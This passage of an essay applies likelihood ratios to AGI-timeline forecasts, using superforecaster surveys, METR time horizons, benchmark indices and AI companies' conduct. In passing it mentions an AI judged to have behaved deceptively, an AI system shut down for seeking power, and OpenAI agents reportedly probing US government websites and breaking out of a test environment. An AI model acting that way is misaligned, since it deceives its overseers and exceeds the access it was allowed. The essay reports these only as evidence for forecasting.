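The ninefold result measures how informative the superforecasters expected the answers to be. Nobody can yet say whether the answers will make anyone's forecasts more accurate. The comparison was also a little uneven, because the team picked the interview questions mostly for their high scores in the one-minute round but picked the platform questions for their popularity. Without one superforecaster's answer to one question, the advantage would be about sixfold.

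### The likelihood ratios behind the forecasts

These conditional forecasts imply likelihood ratios, as the coalition forecasts did. The superforecasters' average probability of extinction was 0.25%, and the experts' was 16.8%. McCaslin and colleagues also report how many times higher each group's probability would be after each event. Combining these averages gives approximate ratios:

| Event | Superforecasters | Experts |
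|---|---|---|
| By 2030, AI systems keep many people from their money, voting, travelling or using the internet | 14 | 2.3 |
| By 2030, developers or experts conclude after a costly incident that a top lab's AI behaved deceptively | 3.2 | 1.1 |
| Until 2030, revenue from deep learning doubles every two years | 2.5 | 1.3 |
| By 2030, experts think extinction-level pathogens will soon be feasible at low cost | 1.9 | 0.8 |
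| By 2050, developers shut down an expensive AI system because it sought power | 2.4 | 1.5 |
| By 2070, AI investment is high and safety efforts look inadequate | 1.3 | 12 |

Most of the ratios are between 1 and 3, which is weak evidence on any of the usual scales. The two large ratios, 14 and 12, should be read with care. The 14 comes almost entirely from one superforecaster, who would go from 0.1% to 10%, a ratio of 111. The other seven would barely move on average. The 12 comes from five experts, whose averages imply a rise from 16.8% to about 71%, though individual experts may not have forecast such a rise.

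The outlier's numbers look extreme but are consistent with each other. This person gave the event a 0.5% chance, and a 10% chance of extinction if the event happens, so this route contributes 0.05%, half of the 0.1% total. If 2030 passes without the event, as the forecaster fully expects, the forecast therefore has to fall to about 0.05%. The numbers also imply that in half of the futures where AI causes extinction by 2100, AI systems would already be shutting people out of ordinary life by 2030. A forecaster who finds that implausible should lower the 10%, and can use the same calculation to work out by how much.

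In a later survey, seven of the superforecasters judged combinations of four events: the exclusion of people from ordinary life, the feasible pathogens, the power-seeking AI, and an accident in which AI kills more than a million people and the world responds badly. The ratio for the accident alone is about 25, again largely because of one strong opinion. Multiplying the four separate ratios gives about 1,500. When the superforecasters assumed all four events would happen, their average probability rose from 0.94% to about 10%, a joint ratio of only about 12. If none of the four happens, the ratio is about 0.3.

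Part of the difference between 1,500 and 12 comes from how the team averaged the answers, which gave a single outlier less weight in the second survey. Two people also raised their starting forecasts in the meantime, one of them from 1% to 4.2%. But the four events plainly share causes. In a world where AI systems seek power, they are also more likely to kill people by accident.

The two groups disagree far more about the starting point than about these events. Moving from 0.25% to 16.8% takes a likelihood ratio of about 80. If all four events happened, a superforecaster who started at 0.25% and applied the joint ratio of 12 would reach only about 3%. The superforecasters had already taken part in the institute's adversarial collaboration on AI risk, a long exercise in which generalist forecasters and AI experts with opposing views worked through their disagreements. Afterward, they still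 gave probabilities far below the experts'.

The team chose the groups partly for their opposing views, so the gap overstates how much experts and superforecasters disagree in general. The cause of the gap is also unclear, because the starting figures are overall judgments that already include everything each person knew about AI. Two people may be 80-fold apart because they began from different reference classes or because they interpreted the same past evidence differently, and forecasts about future events can't show which.

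## Measured AI progress as evidence

Davidson set his prior without using evidence of what AI systems can do. Organisations that test these systems have since measured rapid progress. To update his prior, a forecaster has to judge how much more probable those measurements are if AGI arrives by the end of 2036 than if it doesn't.

### Time horizons

The best-known measurements come from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's 50% time horizon as the length of task, measured by how long a human expert needs, at which the model should succeed half the time. AI agents usually finish several times faster than the experts. METR times people on over a hundred tasks, mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and runs each model six times per task. It then fits a curve of success rate against human time and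 finds the horizon where the curve crosses 50%.

GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes in August 2025. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives about 5 hours for Claude Opus 4.5 and about 12 for Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released two and a half months later. Horizons at an 80% success rate are much shorter. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam) puts them at a few seconds for the best models of early 2020 and 4 hours for Claude Mythos Preview in early 2026.

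Growth in time horizons has also sped up. *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (Greenblatt, 2025) reports that horizons had historically doubled about every 210 days, but took only about 135 days in 2025. The forum post *METR Time Horizons* put growth in early 2026 at about tenfold a year, up from threefold before 2024.

METR warns against relying on the longest horizons. Its *February 2026 progress report* (2026) describes the task set as nearly saturated, meaning that the best models fail few of its tasks. When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026, it posted a notice that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. Cotra explains that the set has few very long tasks and that the human completion times for these are often guesses. The 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6's horizon runs from 5.3 to 66 hours.

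METR's time horizon trend is more reliable than any single horizon estimate. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) allowed for uncertainty in the human task times and found that the doubling time never changed by more than 10%. A systematic error in those times could still shift the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

The same proportional increase in the time horizon doesn't always mean the same improvement in AI, either. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed data on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks taking people 2 minutes are almost as hard for AI as tasks taking 30 minutes. Going from 3 to 30 minutes was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. *General capability* (Lewis, 2026) argues that no measure of AI capability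 has a scale on which one unit always means the same improvement. A straight line on METR's graph is therefore poor evidence that AI is approaching AGI at a constant speed.

### A combined index

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines results from many benchmarks into one score. In *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Lee reports ECI scores of 166 for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, 164 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and 162 for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra set a record of 170 on the mathematics part but scored 164 on software engineering, below Fable's 167.

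Naam reports that among the models METR tested, about five ECI points corresponded to a doubling of the 80% horizon. At that rate, the four points between Sol and Astra would mean a horizon about 1.7 times as long. Since one measure predicts the other so well, a forecaster who has already updated on the horizons should update much less on the index.

METR also studied Anthropic's internal data for 11 weeks. Anthropic's scores on its own version of the index have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* METR attributed most of the acceleration as of October 2026 to AI's help with research.

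Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports several reasons METR gave for caution. The index covers tasks that are easy to check, so it may exaggerate the real improvement, and growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow. Anthropic also removed from the published report most of the evidence that METR found most useful. Naam adds that much of Anthropic's acceleration came from catching up with rivals, and that increased spending may also explain much of it.

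### How often this would happen without AGI

Many benchmarks have saturated without AGI. People write them to challenge current systems, so a benchmark that still attracts attention will often be too easy within a few years. *Interpreting the METR time horizons post* notes that nobody can forecast the benchmark scores of much later systems, because tests hard enough for them don't exist yet. Saturation is almost as probable if AGI doesn't arrive by 2036 as if it does, so its likelihood ratio is close to 1.

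Long horizons are harder to explain without AGI, but one explanation is plausible. Developers train models by reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts and works best when a computer can check success, as it can for much of coding and mathematics. A computer can also check success on most of METR's tasks. AI could therefore keep improving on checkable tasks for years while remaining poor at choosing a research direction or handling a client.

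METR's newest tests support this explanation. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated the measurements in November. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the update added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, and that some capabilities were still growing exponentially. But when models designed new AI evaluations, METR's staff considered none of the evaluations useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

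Zvi's newsletter *AI #196* reported that, in the same month, Claude and Levent Alpoge had proved the Riemann Hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers. The proof is in Lean, a language that lets a computer verify every step. Almost nobody would have predicted this in 2021, but the small probability alone doesn't make it strong evidence for AGI. Its strength as evidence depends on how often AI that can prove such theorems would still lack the other skills AGI needs.

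Work inside AI companies is messier than METR's tasks. Naam finds that AI succeeds 80% of the time on tasks of about 9 minutes at Google and about 16 minutes at OpenAI, after adjusting OpenAI's figure for ambiguous requests and broken tools. The index predicts horizons 41 times as long for Google and 33 times as long for OpenAI.

That gap matters less for a 2036 deadline than for a 2028 one. A task of 2,000 working hours, about a year, can serve as a crude stand-in for AGI. Getting there from 16 minutes by the end of 2036 would take about 13 doublings of the horizon for real work, or one every nine or ten months. That is slower than METR's historical rate, so the size of the gap is only weak evidence against AGI by 2036. Naam's finding that the gap is growing would be stronger evidence, but it is based on less than a year of data.

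OpenAI's *Research acceleration* shows fast improvement on longer tasks at a lower standard of reliability. From March to October 2026, the estimated success rate of its agents rose from 23% to 46% on research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. In October, success rates ranged from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that runs finished models.

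### Earlier forecasts as likelihoods

Probabilities that forecasters published in advance can be used as likelihoods. If one forecaster gave an outcome a 20% chance, another gave it 10%, and it occurred, the likelihood ratio is 2 in favour of the first forecaster's model.

On 14 January 2026, Cotra forecast METR's longest 50% horizon at the end of the year. Her median was 24 hours, with a 20% chance of less than about 15 and a 20% chance of more than about 40. By March she thought her forecast was much too conservative. The long-run trend implied a little under 20 hours. A forecaster who followed that trend, with a median of 18 hours and the same spread as Cotra, would have given about a 9% chance to a horizon above 40 hours. If METR finds that the horizon passed 40 hours, the result will favour Cotra's forecast over the trend-based one by a likelihood ratio of just over 2 (20% to 9%).

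We can make the same comparison for Opus 4.6. Starting from 5 hours, a time horizon that doubles every seven months would reach 6.4 hours after two and a half months, and one that doubles every four months would reach 7.7. The measured 12 hours is closer to the faster trend. But if the measurement error is as wide as METR's confidence interval, a result of 12 hours is only about 1.3 times as probable under the faster trend as under the slower one.

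This ratio compares two models of progress. To get one for AGI by 2036, the forecaster also has to say how probable each model is with and without AGI. Suppose the faster trend is the right one with probability 0.8 if AGI arrives by 2036 and 0.4 if it doesn't. Then the ratio of 1.3 between the trends becomes

(0.8 × 1.3 + 0.2) / (0.4 × 1.3 + 0.6) = 1.1

If later measurements raised the likelihood ratio between the trends to 6, the ratio for AGI would still be only 1.7. It could not exceed 0.8 / 0.4 = 2 even if the faster trend were certain. A forecaster who was right about benchmarks may deserve more trust on that subject, but AGI also depends on things that benchmarks don't measure.

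Comparisons between forecasting models can also change quickly. *AI 2027*, a scenario by the AI Futures Project, included a forecast that time horizons would grow ever faster. In a thread on tdo (2025), *tdko's Shortform*, a commenter noted that the forecast reached 4 hours at 80% success by the end of 2025, while GPT-5 had managed 25 minutes that August. The commenter called this strong evidence against the model and saw no way to close the gap that year. By Naam's figures, Mythos Preview reached 4 hours a few months later. This was later than forecast, but by much less than the GPT-5 result had suggested.

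### How forecasters changed their estimates

Few forecasters report their updates in a way that lets readers calculate a likelihood ratio. Cotra did in 2022, when she raised her probability of transformative AI by 2036 from 15% to 35%. She calculated that this implied a ratio of about 3 for everything she had seen and thought about since 2020.

Measured progress accounted for only part of the change in Cotra's view. She listed her reasons roughly in order of importance, and the first was that she had lowered the bar for "transformative": automating most AI research would now be enough. Lowering the bar changes the hypothesis, so it isn't evidence. Unexpectedly fast progress on benchmarks came near the end of her list. She also described pressure against large changes, which would make her earlier view look unreasonable, and pressure toward expecting transformative AI soon, as most of her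 friends already did.

Greenblatt had found some of the arguments for very fast AI progress fairly compelling. They might have meant an 8-hour horizon by August 2025, but the actual horizon was about a quarter of that. Progress was faster than the historical rate, but without the large jumps those arguments implied.

Forecasters who expect a result should barely update on it. Zvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, says that METR's report on Anthropic moved many people toward shorter timelines. Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up research by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026, but METR estimated that Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast, with a range of 1.3 to 3. Zvi himself updated only slightly because he had already made his major updates. Someone who updated on public trends in the summer and on this report in November should check how much of the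 report was still new information.

### When rival models disagree about the evidence

The essay *Unprecedented catastrophes have non canonical probabilities* argues that evidence may not be able to settle questions like these, using human extinction caused by AI as its main example. One framework treats doom as the natural outcome and another treats safety as natural, but both predict the history of AI so far equally well. The likelihood ratio is therefore about 1, and each side keeps its prior. The same news can also raise the probability of doom under one framework and lower it under the other, so more data may not bring their estimates together.

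A similar disagreement affects AGI forecasts. *METR Time Horizons* predicts that growth will slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning takes up a sizable share of computing budgets, but its median estimate of the time to AGI is still only three years. A more sceptical forecaster could treat the recent speed-up as a one-off gain that uses up the easy progress, and so as slight evidence against AGI by 2036. Someone who expects AI to accelerate its own development would treat the same speed-up as evidence for AGI by then.

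In a reply to the essay, a commenter imagined aliens who have never seen a large meteor strike their planet but can use physics to estimate the danger of one approaching. The commenter argued that everyday evidence about algorithms, economics and politics could similarly settle disputes about AI. The essay's author answered that physicists agree on how meteors work, whereas proponents of the rival views of AI disagree about the mechanism. More data helps settle that disagreement only if the views predict different data.

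Data that both sides predict equally well shouldn't change a forecast, but a forecaster can still update when models disagree about which way the data points. Suppose that under one model, a speed-up has probability 0.6 with AGI by 2036 and 0.3 without it, and under another, the probabilities are 0.4 and 0.5. A forecaster who finds both models equally plausible, whether or not AGI arrives by then, averages the probabilities to get 0.5 with AGI and 0.4 without it. The likelihood ratio is 1.25, which still favors AGI by 2036, but less strongly than the first model's ratio of 2.

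The essay's remedy is for people who disagree to settle in advance on an observable event and which way it should shift their views. AI timelines offer more such events than extinction does. In 2023, Daniel Kokotajlo and Ege Erdil, then a researcher at Epoch, found one. Kokotajlo, who had many ideas for machine-learning experiments but didn't write code, asked when AI assistants could largely replace the engineers he would need. He thought this would probably happen within four years, and Erdil thought it probably wouldn't happen within fifteen. If it happened within four, Erdil would move toward Kokotajlo's view. Otherwise, Kokotajlo would move toward Erdil's.

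### A ratio for the measured trends

The table gives a rough likelihood ratio for each of the main results. The probabilities behind these ratios are the author's judgment, not figures from a source. They describe what someone who knew only Davidson's inputs in 2021 should have expected to see by late 2026.

| Result by late 2026 | If AGI by 2036 | If not | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software horizons have grown from seconds to hours | 0.7 | 0.2 | 3.5 |
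| The capability index is still rising quickly | 0.7 | 0.25 | 2.8 |
| The best models nearly saturate METR's task set | 0.9 | 0.7 | 1.3 |
| Judgment and real research work lag far behind | 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.8 |

Multiplying the four ratios gives about 10, which is too high because the first three results share causes. The next table therefore treats the four results as one piece of evidence. It also splits "not by 2036" into AGI between 2037 and 2060 and AGI after 2060 or never, since fast progress by 2026 is much more probable if AGI is fairly near. Davidson's central estimates put about 5% of the "not by 2036" probability between 2037 and 2060, and Karnofsky's put about 44% there.

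| Estimate | Share of "not by 2036" in 2037–2060 | Results if AGI by 2036 | Results if 2037–2060 | Results if later or never | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 40% | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.15 | 2 |
| Central | 20% | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.03 | 6 |
| High | 10% | 0.4 | 0.15 | 0.01 | 17 |

The author judges the likelihood ratio to be about 6, with a plausible range from 2 to 17. In the central case, the numerator is 0.4 and the denominator is 0.2 × 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.03 = 0.064, which gives a ratio of about 6.

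Most of the range comes from one number, the probability of these results if AGI is many decades away or impossible. The low estimate uses 0.15, which suits a forecaster who thinks training on checkable tasks would often have got this far anyway. The high estimate uses 0.01, which suits someone who thinks hours-long software projects and the reported proof of the Riemann Hypothesis already require most of what AGI needs. METR's results on judgment are the main reason not to use 0.01 in the central case. If METR's next few updates showed judgment catching up with coding, that would greatly strengthen the case for the high estimate.

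These ratios apply only to a prior that leaves out AI's achievements. Davidson's prior already includes the growth in research and computing power, so the probabilities above concern only what developers achieved with those inputs.

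## The behaviour of AI companies as evidence

Benchmarks measure what released AI systems can do. The leaders of AI companies also know about unreleased models and failed experiments, so forecasters try to infer what those leaders know from how their companies act. A company's action is evidence of what its leaders believe, and their belief is evidence of when AGI will arrive. The formula for reports from unreliable sources works here too, with the leaders' belief in place of the event and the action in place of the report.

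### From an action to a date

Let the hypothesis be that AGI arrives by the end of 2036, and let the belief be that AGI will arrive within about five years. The second step, from the belief to the hypothesis, is the weaker one. The author judges the probability that leaders of AI companies hold this belief to be 0.8 if the hypothesis is true and 0.6 if it is false. All other probabilities in this section are also the author's judgment unless a source is named.

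The 0.6 is high because people who expect AGI soon are the most likely to start AI companies, and because the belief helps them raise money. They also see the same public results as everyone else, and the forecaster has already counted those results under capability trends.

Learning for certain that the leaders expect AGI soon therefore has a likelihood ratio of 0.8 / 0.6, or 1.33. Learning for certain that they don't has a ratio of 0.2 / 0.4, or 0.5. An action that bears on the date only through the leaders' belief can't have a ratio outside this range, so it could move a forecaster who starts at 20% no higher than 25% and no lower than 11%.

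The first step depends on how much more probable the action is if the leaders hold the belief than if they don't, and that depends partly on what they stand to lose. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, defines costly signals as statements or actions for which the sender loses something if they back down or break their word. Its examples include public commitments, which tie the sender's hands, and sunk costs such as large investments in testing facilities. A prediction that AGI is near is not a costly signal in this sense, because the speaker loses little if it turns out wrong.

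But an expensive action is evidence of a belief only if people who don't hold the belief would be less willing to pay for it.

### The launch of Sora

On 30 September 2025, OpenAI released a video model called Sora 2 and an app, Sora, for making short AI videos and scrolling through other people's. In *Is Sora the Beginning of the End for OpenAI?*, the computer scientist Cal Newport argued that a company that still expected its technology to run large parts of the economy soon "wouldn't be seeking to make a quick buck" from such videos. He concluded that OpenAI had realized its technology wasn't powerful enough to transform the world by itself.

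Whether launching a video feed is evidence that a company has lost faith in AGI depends on how likely the launch would be if the company had lost faith, compared with how likely it would be if its leaders expected AGI soon. Relying on the first probability alone, because such a launch is easy to imagine, would be pseudodiagnosticity. The dispute is about the second probability.

According to Platformer's *What everyone is saying about Sora*, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told critics that the company mostly needed capital, that almost all its research effort went into AGI, and that he hoped the app would make some money "given all that compute need". Raising money is a reasonable motive for launching products, but a weaker motive for launching this app. As Newport pointed out, the videos were expensive to make, and a $20 monthly subscription covered at most 50 low-resolution ones.

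The Sora app used chips that researchers wanted, which counts against the launch. OpenAI's *Sora 2 is here* (2025) gave a partial answer, describing video models as a step toward AI that understands the physical world. That explains why the company trained the model, but not why it built a feed.

The best reply is probably that the companies are hedging. Leaders who think there is a 60% chance of AGI within five years also think there is a 40% chance that they will still be running an ordinary technology company, which will need popular products. A large company can also launch an app with a small team while most of its researchers work on something else.

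The table shows three ways to judge the launch as it looked in October 2025.

| Reading | Launch if leaders expect AGI soon | Launch if they don't | Ratio for AGI by 2036 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critics' | 0.05 | 0.5 | 0.61 |
| Central | 0.35 | 0.5 | 0.93 |
| Generous to OpenAI | 0.45 | 0.5 | 0.98 |

In the central reading, the launch has probability 0.8 × 0.35 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.38 if AGI arrives by 2036 and 0.6 × 0.35 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.41 if it doesn't. A forecaster who gave AGI by 2036 a 20% probability should therefore have lowered it to 19%. Even using the critics' numbers, the forecaster should have lowered it only to 13%.

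### The closure of Sora

OpenAI announced on 24 March 2026 that it would close its Sora video app. Reuters' *OpenAI announces to shut down AI video app Sora* (2026), Axios' *OpenAI to discontinue Sora video app* (2026) and CNN's *OpenAI is shutting down its Sora video app just months after launch* (2026) all linked the decision to computing power. A source told Reuters that the app had left other teams with less of it. The closure also ended a deal for Disney to invest $1 billion in OpenAI, though no money had changed hands.

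TheWrap's *Sam Altman Says OpenAI and Disney Are Still in Talks About Collaborating* describes an interview in which Altman explained the decision. He wanted to concentrate computing power on "automated researchers and companies", and compared the decision with an earlier one to drop robotics and other projects for the language model GPT-3. GPT-3 was a great success but did not lead to AGI within the next five years, so companies can concentrate their resources in this way without AGI being close.

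Closing Sora is roughly what the critics said a company expecting AGI would do. Newport had written that it was beside the point whether Sora lasted. But if leaders who expect AGI soon are less likely to launch a video feed, they are presumably also more likely to drop one. Anyone who lowered their forecast after the launch should therefore raise it somewhat after the closure.

They should not raise it much, because OpenAI's Sora app was failing. The Decoder's *OpenAI's Sora burned a million dollars a day*, which summarizes a Wall Street Journal report, says users fell from about a million to 500,000. Semafor's *OpenAI shuts down Sora gaming app* (2026) cites a Forbes estimate that the app cost $15 million a day, 15 times the Journal's figure. The app also drew copyright complaints. Tangermann, writing in Futurism about the Journal's report, says OpenAI wanted the computing power for its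 coding and enterprise products. Those products compete with Anthropic's and bring in revenue, which matters to a company preparing to go public.

The author puts the probability of a closure like this, once the app had launched, at 0.5 if the leaders expect AGI soon and 0.35 if they don't. The launch and closure together then have probability 0.35 × 0.5 = 0.175 in the first case and 0.5 × 0.35 = 0.175 in the second, so the whole episode has a likelihood ratio of 1. A critic who keeps the launch probabilities of 0.05 and 0.5, and puts the closure probabilities at 0.9 and 0.3, gets a ratio of 0.76 instead of 0.61.

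*OpenAI's Video Model Sora Could Get a Second Act* (PYMNTS, October 2026) reported that OpenAI was discussing giving a film startup access to Sora. Such a deal could earn money from the model without bringing back the app, so the report hardly changes this estimate.

### Capital spending

Data centres cost far more than a video app. Wachter and Wachter report in *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition* that the five largest US technology firms spent $155 billion on capital projects in 2022 and $380 billion in 2025, and were expected to spend about twice the 2025 figure in 2026.

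Wachter and Wachter try to infer AI companies' expectations from their spending. According to Windfall Trust's *Brief #13*, they assume that companies keep building until another data centre would add no profit. The growth in spending then implies that the companies expect a boom that multiplies productivity in the AI sector by about 2.7. The boom would make the economy between 5 and 58 percentage points larger by 2030, depending on the scenario.

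Even the largest of these booms could happen without AGI, so firms might spend this much while expecting a very profitable but limited technology. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) calls the spending an implicit forecast, but notes that firms may also spend because they fear falling behind a rival or have few other attractive investments. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that the leading AI developers together probably use less than half of the world's AI computing power, so much of the new capacity serves other customers.

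dcahn argued in *AI CapEx Now Hinges on Deus ex machina* that AGI was the only objective that made sense of the investments by Oracle, Meta and CoreWeave. But the same essay observed that spending was rising while prominent AI researchers and executives were lengthening their timelines, which suggests that spending is only loosely connected to beliefs about AGI.

Restraint is also hard to interpret. The interviewer Dwarkesh Patel asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, why he didn't buy more computing power if AGI was imminent. Amodei said that part of him wondered whether revenue would keep growing tenfold a year, but that he couldn't buy $1 trillion a year of computing power for 2027 because Anthropic would go bankrupt if the growth came a year late (Fortune, 2026).

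This is a good answer, but the better restraint fits a belief in early AGI, the weaker heavy spending is as evidence for that belief. *AI Adoption in S&P 500 Firms* (2026) notes that Apple, unlike Google, Meta and Amazon, has not greatly increased its spending. It would be a mistake to count those three as evidence and leave Apple out.

The author gives spending on this scale a probability of 0.7 if the leaders expect AGI soon and 0.4 if they don't. These probabilities treat the spending only as evidence of what the leaders believe. A forecaster who thinks the spending will speed up research should account for that in the computing-power input to Davidson's prior instead.

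### Executives with shares to sell

Altman said in a spring 2026 interview that "something very big and important" was about to happen. OpenAI had just raised $110 billion, according to TheWrap, and was considering a stock market listing. Fortune reported in October 2026 that Amodei was steering Anthropic toward a possible listing at $2 trillion. Executives in this position have reason to predict rapid progress whether or not they expect it.

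Suppose such executives publicly predict AGI soon with probability 0.95 if they believe it and 0.8 if they don't. The prediction then has a likelihood ratio of 1.03 for AGI by 2036. The corresponding probabilities of saying that AGI is far off are 0.05 and 0.2, and that statement has a likelihood ratio of 0.73. As with the reluctant government spokesman, a statement against the speaker's interest is stronger evidence than one that serves it.

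Companies also publish revenue projections, which seem low given the talk of AGI within a few years. The blog post *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Dario Amodei* argues that companies deliberately understate these projections, partly so that they can beat them and partly because people wouldn't believe the real numbers. That may be right, since revenue has so far exceeded the projections. But a forecaster who dismisses the low projections as strategic needs a reason to believe that the companies' short timelines are sincere.

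Share sales are actions, but they are ambiguous too. Platformer reports that OpenAI staff sold $6.6 billion of shares at a $500 billion valuation in the week Sora launched. Someone who expected the company to build AGI soon would have a reason to keep their shares, but also a reason to sell some if nearly all their wealth was in the company.

### Resignations and open letters

Staff who resign in protest often give up money. NDTV reported in September 2026 that an Anthropic researcher had left before his shares vested, warning that AI could kill all humans. Giving up the shares is good evidence that he meant it, but his warning was about danger, and someone could sincerely fear AI whether they expected AGI in 2032 or in 2050.

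Large companies will also produce some such resignations whatever their staff generally believe. Suppose AI companies have 5,000 research staff, and each has a 1 in 2,000 chance of resigning with a public warning in a given year. The chance of at least one such resignation is 92%. If the rate doubles when staff expect AGI soon, the chance rises to 99%, so a single resignation is almost no evidence about when AGI will arrive.

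The number of resignations is more informative. Six in a year would be about five times as probable if the rate had doubled as if it had not. But the rate might have doubled because staff had lost confidence in the company's safety work, not because they expected AGI sooner.

Open letters have the same problem, and signing one is usually a smaller sacrifice than resigning. A letter from current employees who risk their jobs is stronger evidence of belief than one from outsiders. It is evidence about timing only if the signatories say when they expect AGI, or if their concern makes sense only if AGI is close.

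### Pauses and a shelved release

In September 2026, the Associated Press reported that OpenAI had paused training of its latest models after its agents probed US government websites. The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI was also shelving the planned October release of a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, after internal safety tests. Both decisions probably lost the company revenue or time, so they are better evidence of caution than a speech would be.

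OpenAI's pause and shelved release are mainly evidence about safety. They might have probability 0.5 if the company lacks adequate control over its most capable models and 0.1 if it has that control, a ratio of 5. The author gives them probability 0.3 if the company's leaders expect AGI soon and 0.2 if they don't, a ratio of 1.5. Leaders who expect AGI soon may be more careful, but they may also be more reluctant to lose ground to rivals. An agent can break out of its test environment and still lack many of the skills that AGI requires.

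The companies' decisions may also affect when AGI arrives, just as Kennedy's warning could affect the outcome in the CIA's study of the Cuban missile crisis. A pause of a few weeks would hardly matter for a 2036 deadline, but if it led to strict regulation, it could delay AGI by years. A forecaster would have to judge that effect separately.

### A ratio for the companies' conduct

The table shows the author's central estimates. The first two columns of numbers give the probability of the conduct for people at AI companies who expect AGI soon and for those who don't. The next two combine these with the 0.8 and 0.6 from the start of the section.

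| Conduct | If they expect AGI soon | If they don't | If AGI by 2036 | If not | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sora's launch and closure | 0.175 | 0.175 | 0.175 | 0.175 | 1.00 |
| Capital spending | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.64 | 0.58 | 1.10 |
| Executives predict AGI soon | 0.95 | 0.8 | 0.92 | 0.89 | 1.03 |
| At least one resignation with a public warning | 0.99 | 0.92 | 0.976 | 0.962 | 1.01 |
| Pauses and shelved release | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.28 | 0.26 | 1.08 |

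Multiplying the ratios in the last column gives 1.25, which is slightly too high because every item bears on AGI timing through the same belief. It's better to combine the items as evidence of that belief first. If they are independent given the belief, together they are about 3.4 times as probable if people at the companies expect AGI soon as if they don't. The likelihood ratio for AGI by 2036 is then (0.8 × 3.4 + 0.2) / (0.6 × 3.4 + 0.4), or about 1.2.

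| Estimate | Belief if AGI by 2036 | Belief if not | Strength of the conduct as evidence of the belief | Ratio for AGI by 2036 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.45 | 0.8 |
| Central | 0.8 | 0.6 | 3.4 | 1.2 |
| High | 0.9 | 0.5 | 10 | 1.7 |

The low estimate uses the critics' probabilities for Sora and treats the rest of the conduct as weak evidence, with a combined strength of 1.5. The high estimate assumes that people at the companies know much more than outsiders and that their conduct reveals it clearly. The three ratios change a starting probability of 20% to 17%, 23% and 30%.

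Most of the difference between the central and high estimates comes from how well insiders can predict AGI. Even if their conduct were overwhelming evidence that they expect AGI soon, the likelihood ratio would be only 1.33 with the central probabilities for the belief, compared with 1.8 with the high ones. Knowing how accurate their past predictions were would therefore be more useful than more evidence of what they believe.

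## A worked estimate of AGI by 2036

This section estimates the probability that AGI in Davidson's sense will exist by the end of 2036, given that it does not exist by the end of 2026. The estimate combines the base rate with the likelihood ratios for AI's progress and the companies' conduct. Many of the inputs are one person's rough judgments, so the calculation illustrates the method and is not a forecast.

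### The disputed condition

Some people think AGI is already here. According to AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026), Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in September 2026 that "AGI has arrived", and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said "I do think we're there". Both were speaking about GPT-6 Astra, and neither gave a definition or a test. In November, Elon Musk announced that superintelligence had arrived. El Cronista's *Elon Musk, Tesla and SpaceX chief, on AI* (2026) reports that the AI researcher Yann LeCun replied by pointing to the lack of fully self-driving cars.

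One Useful Thing's *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* uses an easier standard than Davidson's, requiring an AI to be as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks that people do with a computer. It finds that Anthropic's newest model "almost" meets that standard but still falls well behind people in important parts of many tasks. The model therefore doesn't meet Davidson's standard either.

A forecaster who isn't sure whether AGI already exists can account for that possibility separately. With a 5% chance that it already exists, and a 15% chance that it arrives by 2036 if it doesn't, the probability of AGI by 2036 is 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.15, or about 19%.

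### The prior at the end of 2026

The calculation uses Davidson's calendar-year prior, with a first-trial probability of 1/300 and one virtual success. By the end of 2026 there will have been 70 failures since 1956, and 10 years will remain. The formula for at least one success in the next 10 trials gives

10 / (300 + 70 + 10 − 1) = 10/379, or about 2.6%

The same inputs gave 16/379, or 4.2%, when calculated from 2020. The estimate is lower now mainly because six of those 16 years have passed. If 2027 also passes without AGI, the prior for the remaining nine years will be 9/379.

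Laplace's rule, with its first-trial probability of 1/2, gives 10/81, or about 12%, which shows how much the prior matters.

The prior odds are 10:369, or 1:36.9. Raising the probability to 20%, which is odds of 1:4, requires a total likelihood ratio of 36.9 / 4, or about 9. Raising it to 50% requires about 37. Starting from Laplace's prior, the required ratios would be only 1.8 and 7.1.

### Applying the ratios

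The author judged the likelihood ratio for capability trends to be 2 in the low case, 6 in the central case and 17 in the high case. For the conduct of AI companies, the ratios were 0.8, 1.2 and 1.7. Multiplying the ratios assumes that the two kinds of evidence are conditionally independent.

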